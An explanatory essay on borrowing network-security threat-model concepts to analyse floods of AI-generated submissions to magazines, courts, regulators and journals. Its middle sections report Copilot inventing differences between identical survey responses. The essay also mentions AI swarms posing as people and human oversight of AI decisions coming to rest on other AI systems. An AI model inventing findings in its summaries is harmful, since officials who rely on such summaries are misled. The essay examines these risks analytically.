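# How network-security concepts shape threat models of AI misuse in deliberative institutions

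## Threat models, deliberative institutions and borrowed concepts

A threat model is a structured account of what someone wants to protect, who or what threatens it, how it could be harmed, and how to respond. Engineers devised threat modelling for computer systems and networks. Courts, regulators, journals and public consultations now receive large volumes of text written with AI, and many people who describe this problem use the engineers' vocabulary. They say that an institution is under a "denial-of-service attack", call a crowd of comments a "Sybil attack", and refer to the senders as "adversaries". Each term carries assumptions about machines and their attackers, only some of which hold for an institution that decides by weighing reasons.

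### The Clarkesworld case

Clarkesworld is a monthly science fiction and fantasy magazine that Neil Clarke founded in 2006. It accepts submissions from anyone and typically received about 1,100 a month in early 2023, Clarke told Quartz. A few had always been plagiarised. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, machine-written stories began to arrive in growing numbers. *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023) reports that by the middle of February, 38% of the month's submissions had led to a ban for the sender. Clarke closed submissions on 20 February. By then the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, he said in a radio interview, WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023). Seven hundred stories in twenty days is close to the magazine's usual pace, so machine-written stories accounted for nearly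 all of the excess.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders open with this case in their February 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*. They describe the magazine as one of many systems that had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received. A short story takes days or weeks to write and probably won't sell, so only people who cared about writing submitted one, and a small team could keep up with the reading. Chatbots let people submit stories without that effort, but reading each one still took the team as long as before.

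It is doubtful that anyone meant to attack Clarkesworld. Clarke told WDIY that the senders were mostly people after quick money, who had found the magazine on lists shared by promoters of online "side hustles." Magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions received the most. "They're just inadvertently burying us in all of their junk," he told Quartz.

Calling such a flood an attack still has practical value. Clarke acted much as a security engineer would. He kept his detection criteria secret because senders who knew them would adapt, and he has since had to revise his filters regularly as the patterns shifted. The term also draws attention to the resource that was running out, the editors' reading time, and prompts institutions to plan for the next surge.

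The first loss concerns the purpose that the word implies. Someone who wanted to put Clarkesworld out of service would have welcomed the closure, but someone who hoped to sell it a story had just lost a buyer. This difference affects which remedies would work. Clarke hoped that ChatGPT would start charging users, which he expected to end the problem at once. A small fee may well deter someone looking for an easy profit, but it would do much less to deter a determined saboteur.

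The word also makes some defences look natural that an editor might otherwise hesitate to use. Clarke listed several that magazines might try, such as taking work only from known authors, blocking people who mask their location, and banning whole regions. He worried that such measures would raise barriers for new and international writers. Three countries sent most of the fake stories in early 2023, and he declined to name them because legitimate authors lived there too. A regional ban would also have become outdated. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, found that the United States had become the main source, and that senders were moving from fully generated stories to partly generated ones.

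Since reopening in March 2023, Clarkesworld has used an automated check that diverts suspicious stories into a separate queue, which only Clarke reads. He bans a sender only when he is certain the story was generated. If he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer scrutiny next time. Stories diverted by mistake go back to the main queue hours or, at worst, a couple of weeks late, and the magazine has published some of them. Clarke calls the check a "pressure valve", meant to protect his team's attention more than to save time. He says it has helped the magazine get through surges much worse than the one that closed it, though it gives him substantial extra work. The magazine logged 14,805 submissions in 2025, excluding the generated stories that led to bans.

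### What a threat model contains

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *threat modeling* defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of, for example, a piece of data, a computer or a whole environment. Practitioners often work from four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*: what the team is building, how it could fail, what the team will do in response, and whether that work was good enough. The answers usually cover five elements. For Clarkesworld, they might be as follows.

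- Asset, the thing worth protecting: the editors' reading time, and the open door for unknown writers that this time pays for.
- Adversary, the party the design must withstand: people who submit generated stories for money.
- Capability, what that party can do: produce a complete story in minutes and send it at no cost.
- Vulnerability, the weakness that lets the capability do harm: the magazine had no limit on volume except the labour of writing.
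- Response: close, then reopen with a separate queue.

Four of these are easy to fill, but the adversary is awkward because the people in question wanted the magazine to stay in business and buy from them. Threat modelling can do without an adversary. NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event with the potential to do harm, which covers a literal flood as well as a burglar. But Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that some security communities also use "threat" for the person or group behind the harm. A reader who sees the word in a court's report on AI filings may therefore think the writer is accusing someone when the writer only meant to describe a risk.

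Where engineers do specify an adversary, they do so by making assumptions about it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, set down a general threat model in 2003. Arkko and Farrell (2020) recount in *Internet Threat Model Evolution* that the model assumed the machines at the two ends of a conversation had not been compromised and put the attacker in the network between them. It left other dangers largely out of scope because protecting against them was too hard. Writing for the Internet Architecture Board, Barnes goes further and describes an "idealized" eavesdropper who can compromise communications across the whole internet without detection. This eavesdropper need not exist, because the description is there to set the standard that a design has to meet. Engineers revise the description when they learn of new attacks.

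That habit is harmless among engineers, who know that the attacker is assumed for the sake of analysis. It becomes risky in an institution where the word "attacker" can be applied to actual people waiting for an answer. The 2003 model also fits badly because it assumes that both ends of the conversation are sound and places the threat in the channel between them. At Clarkesworld, the channel worked and the doubt was about the author at the other end.

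A threat model also has to state what counts as harm. Information security sorts harms by three goals, which NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) defines for the US federal government. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information, which would include sealed filings in a court and the names of anonymous reviewers at a journal. Integrity means that the information is authentic and nobody has improperly altered or destroyed it, so a comment sent in the name of someone who never wrote it violates integrity. Availability means that people can access the information or the system when they need it.

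The standard defines a loss of availability as a disruption of access or use, regardless of who caused it or why. Clarkesworld's closure was a loss of availability by this definition, whatever the senders intended. An institution can therefore record that a flood has reduced its availability, and act on that, without deciding whether anyone attacked it.

### Three terms from network security

*Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley and Rescorla, 2006) defines a *denial-of-service attack* as one in which one or more machines target a victim and try to stop it from doing useful work, usually by overloading it. The attack is "distributed" when the traffic comes from many machines, often ones the attacker has taken over. Intent is part of the concept. *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, a study of overloaded web sites, describes such an attack as "an explicit attempt by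 attackers" and classifies a surge of ordinary visitors separately, as a flash event. However, Handley and Rescorla's survey also includes junk email, which can bury legitimate messages even though its senders don't intend to deny service to anyone. Of the cases in the survey, junk email most resembles Clarkesworld's flood.

In a *Sybil attack*, one entity presents many identities so that a system counts it as many independent participants. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* considers networks that guard against faulty or hostile machines by spreading work across many machines. This safeguard fails if the seemingly separate machines are really one entity. The paper also shows that the attack is hard to rule out without a central authority to vouch for identities.

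The word *adversary* has several technical senses. NIST's glossary entry includes a person, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to, and also an entity that merely lacks authorisation to see or change some information. The IADC Lexicon's entry reproduces notes from the US Department of Homeland Security in which an adversary may be hypothetical, invented for an exercise, and may intend harm without having the means to do it. In ordinary English an adversary is simply an enemy, and people disagree about how much the difference matters when the word is used outside technical work.

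### What makes an institution deliberative

A deliberative institution takes submissions from people and ought to decide by weighing the reasons in them. Courts, regulators' consultations and scholarly journals are all examples, though they have the features described below to quite different degrees.

Standing to speak is open, in that anyone the rules entitle to take part may do so without first proving that the contribution will be worth reading. A public consultation typically hears from anybody. A court hears only people with a legal stake in a dispute, but any of them may file. The practical case for openness is that an institution cannot know beforehand who has the fact or argument it lacks. Clarke made a version of this case when he told Quartz that a magazine that dealt only with authors it already knew would stagnate.

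Deliberative institutions are supposed to decide on the basis of reasons. If ten thousand comments praise a draft safety rule and one shows that the rule would make a valve fail, the regulator should change the rule because of that one comment. Somebody therefore has to understand each submission. Sorting and summarising can reduce this work, but a comment cannot count as a reason unless someone has understood it, either in the original or in a fair summary. This makes an institution that weighs reasons more vulnerable to large numbers of submissions than one that only counts votes.

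Readers also presume sincerity. They assume that the speaker exists, means what the text says and has not knowingly lied, and they investigate when they have reason to doubt this. Clarkesworld asks each author to tick a declaration that no AI tool had a part in the story, and it may ban anyone who misrepresents the facts. This presumption spares editors from having to investigate every author before reading a page, but dishonest senders exploit it.

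The fiction magazine Clarkesworld is a borderline case in this category. It accepts submissions from anyone, reads for merit and relies on the author's word, but its editors exercise taste and don't owe anyone a reasoned judgment. Closing for several weeks to clear a backlog would be far more serious for a court than for a magazine.

A server, by comparison, receives data in packets, small blocks with a fixed format, and may discard a malformed one. Handley and Rescorla mention routers that usually drop a type of packet once common in attacks, and firewalls that drop packets without notifying the sender. The operator has no obligation to accept a packet. If a dropped packet came from a legitimate user, the user's software will often send another, and no one will notice the delay.

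A network filter can discard a packet for bad form alone, but bad form is only weak evidence against a grievance. A rambling, badly formatted claim may come from someone without a lawyer or someone writing in a second language, and the claim may be good. Courts turn away defective papers, but the clerk will usually tell the filer what is wrong and allow a correction. Someone whose filing was discarded without notice might never file again.

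### How to test a borrowed concept

Courts may still have something to learn from network security despite this contrast, because an analogy can fail in one respect and hold in another. Psychologists and philosophers of science have developed a way to assess the parts of an analogy separately.

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, treats a domain of knowledge as a system of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An analogy carries relations from a familiar source domain to a less familiar target domain. Gentner's best-known example likens an atom to the solar system. The relation that carries over is that a lighter body revolves around a heavier one that attracts it, while attributes of the sun, such as being yellow and hot, do not. In *Analogy*, a later summary of the field, Gentner (2025) writes that objects correspond by the role they play in the shared structure,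 and that people have a "systematicity bias" in choosing which common features to attend to, preferring relations that are connected to each other, for instance as causes and effects, over isolated resemblances.

This theory describes how people draw analogies and doesn't guarantee that they draw them well. The bias toward connected relations explains much of an analogy's power to suggest new ideas, and also how a borrowed term can bring in more than its user intended. For example, someone who accepts that a flood of filings is an attack is then inclined to fill in an attacker, a motive and a perimeter to defend.

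In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished three parts of an analogy, using the example of physicists modelling a gas as a collection of colliding billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of properties that balls and molecules share, such as motion and impact. The negative analogy consists of properties known to belong only to the balls, such as colour. The neutral analogy consists of properties not yet known to be in either group. Hesse thought these the most valuable to a scientist because they suggest what to investigate next.

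Put together, the two accounts give a usable procedure:

1. List the relations that hold in the source, especially the causal ones, and leave out surface features.
2. Match the objects in the target to those in the source by role.
3. Check each relation in the target against evidence, and mark it positive, negative or neutral.
4. Where a relation fails, find out which others depended on it, and withdraw any conclusion that rested on them.

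A firewall is a device or program that restricts which traffic can reach the machines behind it. If somebody calls the editor who screens a journal's manuscripts "our firewall", the manuscripts correspond to traffic and the peer reviewers to the machines behind the firewall.

| Relation in the source | In the target | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming traffic passes through the firewall before it reaches the machines inside | Manuscripts pass the editor before reviewers see them | Positive |
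| Screening spares the machines inside from unwanted load | Screening spares the reviewers' time | Positive |
| The firewall applies rules that its operator wrote in advance, with no grasp of what the traffic means | The editor can apply a word limit this way, but has to read a paper to judge its merit | Negative |
| Nobody has to explain a blocked packet | The author expects a decision and may dispute it | Negative |
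| A firewall that runs out of memory usually cuts off everything behind it | An editor with too many manuscripts might close the journal, fall behind or wave papers through | Neutral |

The failure in the third row is the most damaging. A firewall can inspect a packet with little effort because applying a rule requires no understanding, so an operator can often handle more traffic by adding more filtering. But an editor who screens for merit uses the same kind of expert attention that screening is supposed to save. "Strengthen the firewall" is therefore reasonable advice for a network but doubtful advice for a journal, unless the journal can find a test that takes little effort and is fair to authors.

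The neutral row has to be checked against the evidence, which is mixed. Clarkesworld closed submissions completely in February 2023, much as a firewall shuts when its memory is full. Schneier and Sanders report that some other institutions also closed their submissions, while others used AI to help sort them, as courts have done with litigation and some peer reviewers with papers. An overloaded editor can choose how to fail, as Clarke did when he reopened with a second queue.

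## Treating a democracy as an information system

Clarke had only one magazine to protect, but in 2018 Bruce Schneier and the political scientist Henry Farrell proposed applying the same kind of analysis to a whole country, to understand the disinformation campaigns of the time, including Russia's around the 2016 US presidential election. *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (Farrell and Schneier, 2018) calls these campaigns "soft cyber" attacks because they manipulate expectations and shared beliefs. It treats the whole polity, meaning a state together with its citizens and institutions, as an information system with its own attack surfaces and threat models.

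Henry Farrell and Bruce Schneier thought that existing approaches each missed something. Deterrence theory, developed during the Cold War, deals with governments that threaten one another, while computer security mostly protects one system at a time. *Propaganda and the Weakening of Trust in Government* (Schneier on Security, 2018) describes a case from Ukraine that neither approach fits. After protests brought down a Russia-friendly government, Russia tried to hack the system that would announce the results of a new election, apparently so that false numbers would discredit the vote. The attempt failed at the last moment. Had it worked, many Ukrainians would have had reason to doubt the outcome even if officials had counted every ballot correctly.

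In computer security, an attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could try to enter or disrupt a system. For a web server, it might include the login page and the employee who resets passwords. In *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, Farrell and Schneier locate a democracy's attack surface in the mechanisms by which a society learns who its citizens are and what they want. They treat voting as the most important, followed by the census, and give less weight to public comment on regulations. People's beliefs about these mechanisms are also part of the attack surface, since someone can damage an election just by convincing the losers that it was rigged.

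This account treats a consultation as a way of finding out what the public wants, more like a census than a court. It covers how fake comments distort a regulator's picture of public opinion, but offers less on the value of a single good argument, such as the comment about the valve.

### Common and contested political knowledge

The proposal rests on a distinction between common and contested political knowledge, which Farrell and Schneier (2018) explain for a general audience in *Information Attacks on Democracies*. Common political knowledge is what people in a society broadly agree on, whether or not they like it, such as who rules and roughly how the government works. Contested political knowledge covers what they disagree about, such as tax rules or how large a part the state should play in the economy. Democracies and autocracies need common and contested knowledge about different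 things.

| Question | Stable democracy | Stable autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who will hold power in the long run, and with what goals? | Contested | Common |
| How does the country choose its leaders, and is the process fair? | Common | Common knowledge not required |
| Which other political groups exist, how much support do they have, and who might join forces? | Common | Contested |

A democracy benefits from uncertainty about who will govern next, because rival parties then have to persuade voters, and voters hear a wider range of ideas. But this only works if people agree on how elections run and know what each party stands for. An autocracy depends on everyone expecting the rulers to stay in power. It also benefits when potential opponents don't know who else would join them, since this can stop an opposition party from forming.

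Farrell and Schneier's example is Tunisia before the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began there in late 2010. The government required everyone to support it in public, so citizens who hated the regime couldn't tell how many others were only pretending to support it. The government also prevented possible opponents from forming coalitions, but it didn't pay attention to Facebook in time. People used the site to tell one another how much they detested their rulers, and the strength of the opposition went from contested to common knowledge. When an incident set off a protest, they could organise mass demonstrations quickly.

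Most of these citizens probably learned little new about the government, but they did learn about each other. Game theorists reserve the term "common knowledge" for something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Farrell and Schneier define it more loosely as broad agreement, but their Tunisian example depends on something close to the stricter sense.

The Tunisian example also shows a limit of the security vocabulary. Engineers usually write a threat model from the standpoint of whoever wants to protect the system. From the Tunisian government's standpoint, citizens who told each other the truth were attacking it. Calling something an attack therefore doesn't establish that the system deserves protection. An agency that feels attacked by commenters still has to ask whether they have a fair complaint.

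Flooding has the opposite effect to the conversations on Facebook. The essay on Schneier on Security, drawing on the work of the scholar Molly Roberts, describes how China and Russia learned to fill online discussion with nonsense and distraction. Opponents of these regimes struggled to talk to each other or to tell truth from falsehood, and became demoralised. This kept knowledge about the opposition contested, which benefits an autocracy.

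In a democracy, the same technique makes people unsure of things they need to agree on, such as which groups are real and what their fellow citizens think. Russian trolls in the United States, for instance, tried to get Black Lives Matter protesters and their opponents to march at the same time and place, to create conflict and an appearance of chaos. Farrell and Schneier explain that similar campaigns stabilise Russia and destabilise the United States because each kind of regime needs its people to know different things. An analysis of the messages alone would miss this.

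Flooding at the magazine Clarkesworld left editors without enough time to read submissions, whereas the flooding that Farrell and Schneier describe confuses people about one another. A consultation can suffer either harm without the other. Ten thousand fake comments might mislead a regulator about public opinion even if they are easy to sort. If the comments were sincere, they might give an accurate picture but take months to read.

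### Insiders and foreigners

Farrell and Schneier also argue that a democracy should treat insiders' attacks on common political knowledge as just as threatening as the same attacks by foreigners. They compare a November 2016 statement by "Guccifer 2.0", a front for Russian military intelligence, that the Democrats were likely to hack the presidential election with a tweet by President Donald Trump two years later. Trump claimed, without evidence, that Democrats were trying to steal Senate elections in Florida and Arizona. Both statements could undermine confidence in voting, but people had retweeted Trump's more than 270,000 times by the time the essay appeared.

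Retweets measure how far a claim travelled but don't show how many people lost confidence because of it. The research on 2016 that the essay cites gives better support. In a book on the election, John Sides, Michael Tesler and Lynn Vavreck found little sign that Russia's campaign had lasting effects that anyone could measure. Yochai Benkler and colleagues found that Fox News did far more to spread false stories than any Russian effort.

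Insiders understand the country's politics better than foreign attackers do and often have more resources. They are also harder to deter. The government can impose sanctions on a Russian agency, but acting against its own citizens' speech raises constitutional problems, and deterrence does little when the attacker is the president.

In one of the essay's domestic examples, the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, consulted the public on repealing its "net neutrality" rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. Fake comments in favour of repeal flooded in. Farrell and Schneier write that the purpose was partly to devalue public comments in general, so that the public's real support for the rules would no longer matter. They offer no direct evidence of this motive. As at Clarkesworld, we can't infer what the senders wanted from the damage, because someone who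 only wanted to make one side look more popular could have sent the same comments and discredited the process by accident.

A country can make its institutions harder to damage even if it can't punish the most likely attackers. Farrell and Schneier recommend paper voting records with random audits after each election, limits on automated accounts, and openness about political funding, which would make it harder for foreign groups to work with domestic ones. They also recommend better government comment platforms, but only as a minimal first step. An audit gives the losing side a reason to accept the result, regardless of who has cast doubt on it. It can also catch a faulty counting machine that nobody tampered with.

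Deciding what to defend is harder, because the boundary between the two kinds of knowledge moves, as Cold War Daily's largely favourable commentary *'Common knowledge attacks'* (2018) points out. Government-run health care is controversial in the United States and settled in Australia, and American opinion could change. Such shifts are part of ordinary politics. Farrell and Schneier themselves count many forms of gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one side, among the manipulations that US law permits. A campaigner who proves that a district map is unfair makes people doubt something they had taken for granted. That proof may affect public confidence in the same way as a false claim of fraud, so a rule about protecting confidence is not enough to tell the two apart, and someone has to judge the evidence.

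The proposal may also create pressure to identify people. If a democracy needs to know who is real, an obvious defence is to make speakers prove who they are. Responding to a later essay by the same two authors, Riana Pfefferkorn (2019) warns in *Essay in the Boston Review* against being too quick to sacrifice anonymous speech, which has a long tradition in the United States.

### Harm without an attacker

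Even a threat model that includes insiders assumes that someone is misusing AI, but Hartzog and Silbey (2025) describe damage that requires no misuse. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, which the UC Law Journal published in 2026, the two Boston University law professors call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. They argue that the harm comes from using AI as its makers designed it, whatever those makers intend, and say explicitly that they aren't describing a neutral tool that people might misuse.

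The argument rests on affordances, the properties of an object that encourage some uses and discourage others, as a mug encourages lifting. According to this argument, AI systems encourage people to hand over work, which then harms institutions in three ways.

- Expertise declines. Staff who rely on a system that seems accurate get less practice, and know-how no longer passes from one employee to the next. This happens even when the system's answers are right.
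- Decisions lose their points of reflection and dispute. When software decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn that the cost has risen without learning whether there was a good reason. There may also be no employee in a position to object to the rule.
- People become isolated. They deal less with colleagues and get less practice at handling disagreement, which an institution needs in order to adapt.

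The second of these matters most to an institution that decides by weighing reasons. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who imposes a sentence far above the prosecutor's recommendation and explains that an AI system calculated the best term in an "unknowable but reliable manner". The judge is trying to avoid bias, but the defendant has no reasoning to challenge, and a more accurate system wouldn't supply it. This argument is stronger than their claims about what AI can't do, such as produce original ideas, because better systems could prove those claims wrong.

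Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026 that the article never specifies what it compares AI with. In his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that Hartzog and Silbey measure AI against institutions as they ought to work. Actual courts and universities often fall short, and AI might repair some of their failings. Paul Horwitz explains in a Jotwell review of the exchange that, for someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect AI help may be no help at all.

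Horwitz adds that respect for institutional roles was declining well before AI, and he compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. He thinks the two sides also disagree about how to handle risk. Perlman weighs drawbacks against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey could be applying a precautionary principle, under which a possible irreversible catastrophe justifies restrictions even before anyone can measure it.

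Perlman's objection is a strong argument against the phrase "death sentence". It does not resolve the difficulty for threat modelling, because AI could benefit a court overall and still weaken some part of it that nobody is attacking.

A small experiment shows how this could happen in a consultation. In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, Kucharski tested Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot on made-up survey data. He created 2,000 short responses about emotions, labelled them "UK", and labelled a copy of the set "US". He then shuffled all 4,000 together and asked Copilot how the two countries differed. Copilot described differences in tone, intensity and wording in detail, although the two sets of responses were identical.

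Kucharski then took 200 statements about career aspirations and copied them under five country labels. A keyword analysis by Copilot gave the same result for every country, as it should have. But when he asked for more detail, Copilot produced figures in which Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts.

Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, reran the test without the real country names and found that models could still invent differences, so national stereotypes can't be the whole explanation. Kucharski used Copilot's default mode. He notes that some "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, do spot the duplicates, typically by running code that counts them, but that counting works less well on real responses, where people word the same point differently. His test shows that the failure can occur with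 ordinary settings, but not how often it occurs in practice.

Suppose an official used such a tool to ask how small and large businesses had responded to a draft rule. The tool might report a disagreement that nobody had expressed, and the regulator might change the rule to resolve it. The respondents would have been honest and the official would have acted in good faith. A check for tampering would find nothing, because the original comments would be intact and the error would be in the summary that the official read instead.

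People used to looking for attacks can miss such a case. David Rosenthal describes Kucharski's test in *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog about AI-enabled denial-of-service attacks. He uses it, after a passage on AI swarms (groups of coordinated AI agents that pose as people), to show how easily AI builds on stereotypes. That is a reasonable worry about propaganda, but the test involved no hostile traffic, and a filter against swarms would not have corrected Copilot's answer.

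### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. All three serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering.

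Taxation is the clearest example. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI came to do most of the work, the government could be funded by taxes on AI profits instead, and that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which draw much of their income from sources such as oil and can therefore be less responsive to their people.

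Competition would push firms and governments to hand decisions to AI. A firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Resistance in one area could fail because of events in another. For instance, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies enriched by AI could use their wealth to influence the state.

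The argument is a forecast that depends on AI becoming a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. Rentier states offer evidence for one step, the connection between a government's income and its responsiveness. They don't show that the other steps will hold or that voters would fail to react.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that public consultations and protests might become less effective as the state comes to need less cooperation from its people. Farrell and Schneier's model would not capture this change. Every comment in a consultation could be genuine, and common political knowledge about how the process worked could remain intact, while the comments had less and less effect on what the government did.

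### Listing failures as well as enemies

NIST's definition of a threat doesn't require an enemy, so someone who wants to keep the security approach could add bad summaries and fading expertise to the threat model. Adding them helps more with some harms than with others.

It works well for the Copilot failure. A regulator can write down "the summary reports differences that are not in the responses" and test for it before relying on a tool. Kucharski's method of duplicating responses is one such test. Another is to randomly shuffle the labels on real responses and rerun the analysis. If the tool still reports equally striking differences between small and large businesses, those differences probably didn't come from what the businesses wrote.

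Declining expertise is harder to handle this way. Each task that staff hand over may save time and turn out well, and the loss appears only over years, so there is no incident to detect. An agency could respond by having its staff read a share of submissions unaided. But security measures mostly keep unwanted things out, whereas the agency adopted this tool because it was useful. It has to weigh the lost skill against the time saved, and a list of threats would include only the loss. Hartzog and Silbey call "risk-management guardrails" insufficient and want outright bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance.

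A threat model can identify gradual disempowerment as a danger but can list few responses to it, because the pressure comes from competition between firms and between states, which no single court or regulator controls. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's last question, whether the work was good enough, raises a further difficulty because an institution may have nobody able to answer it. After most attacks, staff can still recognise the damage, but officials who haven't read submissions themselves for years may be unable to tell a faithful summary from a plausible one. They could ask another AI system to check, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that human review of AI decisions may come to depend on such checks.

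## Floods of submissions compared with denial-of-service attacks

Most denial-of-service attacks work by giving a machine more to do than it can handle. Submissions can overload an office in much the same way, regardless of why they were sent. The resulting backlog is easier to notice than a loss of expertise, which can go undetected for years.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose an office's staff spend 50 hours a week reading submissions, at 15 minutes each. They can read 200 a week. If 320 arrive every week, the backlog grows by 120 a week and reaches 1,200 after ten weeks. Someone who writes in then will wait six weeks while the staff read the submissions ahead in the queue.

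Suppose an office receives *a* submissions each week and its staff can read *c* each week. When *a* is larger than *c*, the backlog after *t* weeks is (*a* − *c*) × *t*, and the delay in weeks is the backlog divided by *c*.

The delay continues after the surge ends. If arrivals drop back to 200 a week, staff can only keep up with new submissions, and the queue stays at 1,200. Even if arrivals dropped to 150, the office would need 24 weeks to clear the queue. An overloaded web server usually recovers sooner because unanswered requests soon expire, while unread benefit claims stay in the queue.

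Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) write in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that many government services run close to capacity, partly because of tight budgets and legal duties to keep overheads low.

### More submissions or longer ones

Now suppose that arrivals stay at 200 a week but the submissions become longer and more complex, so that each takes 24 minutes to read. The staff can then read only 125 in their 50 hours a week. The backlog grows by 75 a week and reaches 750 after ten weeks. At 125 a week, the staff would need six weeks to clear it, so the delay is again six weeks.

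| | Usual week | More submissions | Longer submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions that arrive each week | 200 | 320 | 200 |
| Minutes to read each one | 15 | 15 | 24 |
| Hours of reading needed (50 available) | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Submissions the staff can read each week | 200 | 200 | 125 |
| Backlog after ten weeks | 0 | 1,200 | 750 |
| Delay after ten weeks | None | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |

Schmitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of surges that AI tools cause and that substantially strain a service. Quantitative flooding is an increase in the number of requests, and qualitative flooding is an increase in the complexity of each request. Qualitative flooding was more common in the 84 possible cases they collected.

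A remedy for too many submissions may be useless against submissions that are too long. If 180 people send one submission each and another 20 send seven each, 320 arrive, and a limit of one per person reduces the total to 200. The same limit does nothing if 200 people each send one long submission, or if 320 people each write once. A limit on length would help with the long submissions, though someone with a complicated case may need the space.

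An institution can suffer both kinds of flooding at once. In *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, computer scientist David Rosenthal gives the example of a study by Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues of manuscripts sent to the journal *Organization Science*. The researchers found that submissions had risen by 42% since the release of ChatGPT, and that manuscripts with more AI-written text tended to be harder to read, according to standard formulas that use features such as word and sentence length.

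These two effects multiply. If each manuscript took 20% longer to read, 42% more manuscripts would mean about 70% more reading time. The 20% is only an illustration, since Gartenberg and colleagues measured the prose and not reviewers' time.

### Cheap to send, expensive to read

Rosenthal explains that distributed denial-of-service attacks work when an attacker can use up the victim's resources with less effort than the victim needs to supply them. He dealt with this problem when he helped design LOCKSS, a system that libraries use to preserve digital publications. Computers in LOCKSS request services from one another, and if asking takes less effort than answering, an attacker can exhaust the system's resources with "large numbers of ostensibly valid service requests". The designers therefore made the requester invest more effort than the supplier at every stage of an exchange, an approach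 they call effort balancing.

Written submissions usually used to take longer to write than to read, although nobody designed the process that way. Someone who spent three hours on a letter that took 15 minutes to read had spent twelve times as long on it as the reader. If a chatbot cuts the writing time to three minutes, the reader spends five times as long as the sender.

Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, took 54 seconds to write up an experiment he had never performed, using an OpenAI tool called Prism. Reading papers hasn't become correspondingly easier. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of the preprint server arXiv, told the journalist Elizabeth Gibney that moderators often can't recognise a worthless AI-written paper from its abstract, or even by skimming the full text.

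Schmitz and colleagues suggest that the services most at risk have relied on the difficulty of applying to keep demand down. That difficulty presumably deterred people with good claims as well as bad ones. When applying gets easier, some of the extra submissions will come from people who were always entitled to apply but had found it too hard. An office may then have too much to read even if there is nothing it should refuse.

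### Flash events

When legitimate users cause an overload, network engineers call it a flash event or flash crowd rather than a denial-of-service attack. "Flash crowd" comes from Larry Niven's 1973 novella of that name, in which teleportation lets thousands of people rush to the scene of news events. On the web, a flash event might follow breaking news or a link from a popular site.

In *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (2002), Jaeyeon Jung, Balachander Krishnamurthy and Michael Rabinovich used logs from real web servers to look for ways to tell flash events from attacks. Two logs recorded flash events. One came from a site where viewers could play along with a television show, and 71% of its 13 million requests that day arrived within 100 minutes. The other came from a site that posted live results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. For hostile traffic, they used two logs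 of password-guessing attempts and five of Code Red, a worm that spread between web servers in 2001.

One difference was how often each client, meaning each address that contacted the site, sent a request. During the flash events this rate held steady or fell. Traffic rose because more people came, and each of them sent requests more slowly when the server slowed down. The attacking machines didn't adjust to the server. The Code Red traffic came at a fixed three or six requests a minute from each source, while a single address guessing passwords would typically send 600 to 1,000 a minute.

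Jung and colleagues also checked whether the visitors had been to the site before. Few individual addresses had, even in the flash events, so they grouped addresses that were close together on the network into clusters. In the flash events, 42.7% of the clusters at the television site and 82.9% at the Chilean site had sent requests before the surge began. In the four Code Red logs that allowed the comparison, the share ranged from 0% to 14.3%. They reason that legitimate visitors tend to come from networks where somebody had already taken an interest in the site, whereas an attacker uses whatever machines were easy to hijack.

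The contrast is large, but the attack figures are based on very little traffic. Each of those four logs contained between 28 and 192 hostile requests, far too few to overload a server by volume. The study defines denial of service broadly, as any attempt to undermine a site, so it includes Code Red.

Jung and colleagues recommend that an overloaded server choose which requests to drop based on the request rate and earlier visits from the same cluster. They acknowledge that this is biased against people in small clusters, which are less likely to have visited before, but think it worthwhile because the server can't answer everyone anyway and would serve more legitimate users overall.

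Their results suggest, though they did not study the question, that the same rule would work badly in an open consultation. A regulator that took earlier contact as a sign of legitimacy would favour trade associations and regular campaigners. It would flag a small-business owner who writes for the first time because a draft rule threatens her livelihood, even though an open consultation is meant to find views like hers. At the television site, 57.3% of the clusters in the flash event were new. A regulator that turned away newcomers could lose facts that no one else would supply, which is a more serious loss than a few viewers being disappointed for an evening.

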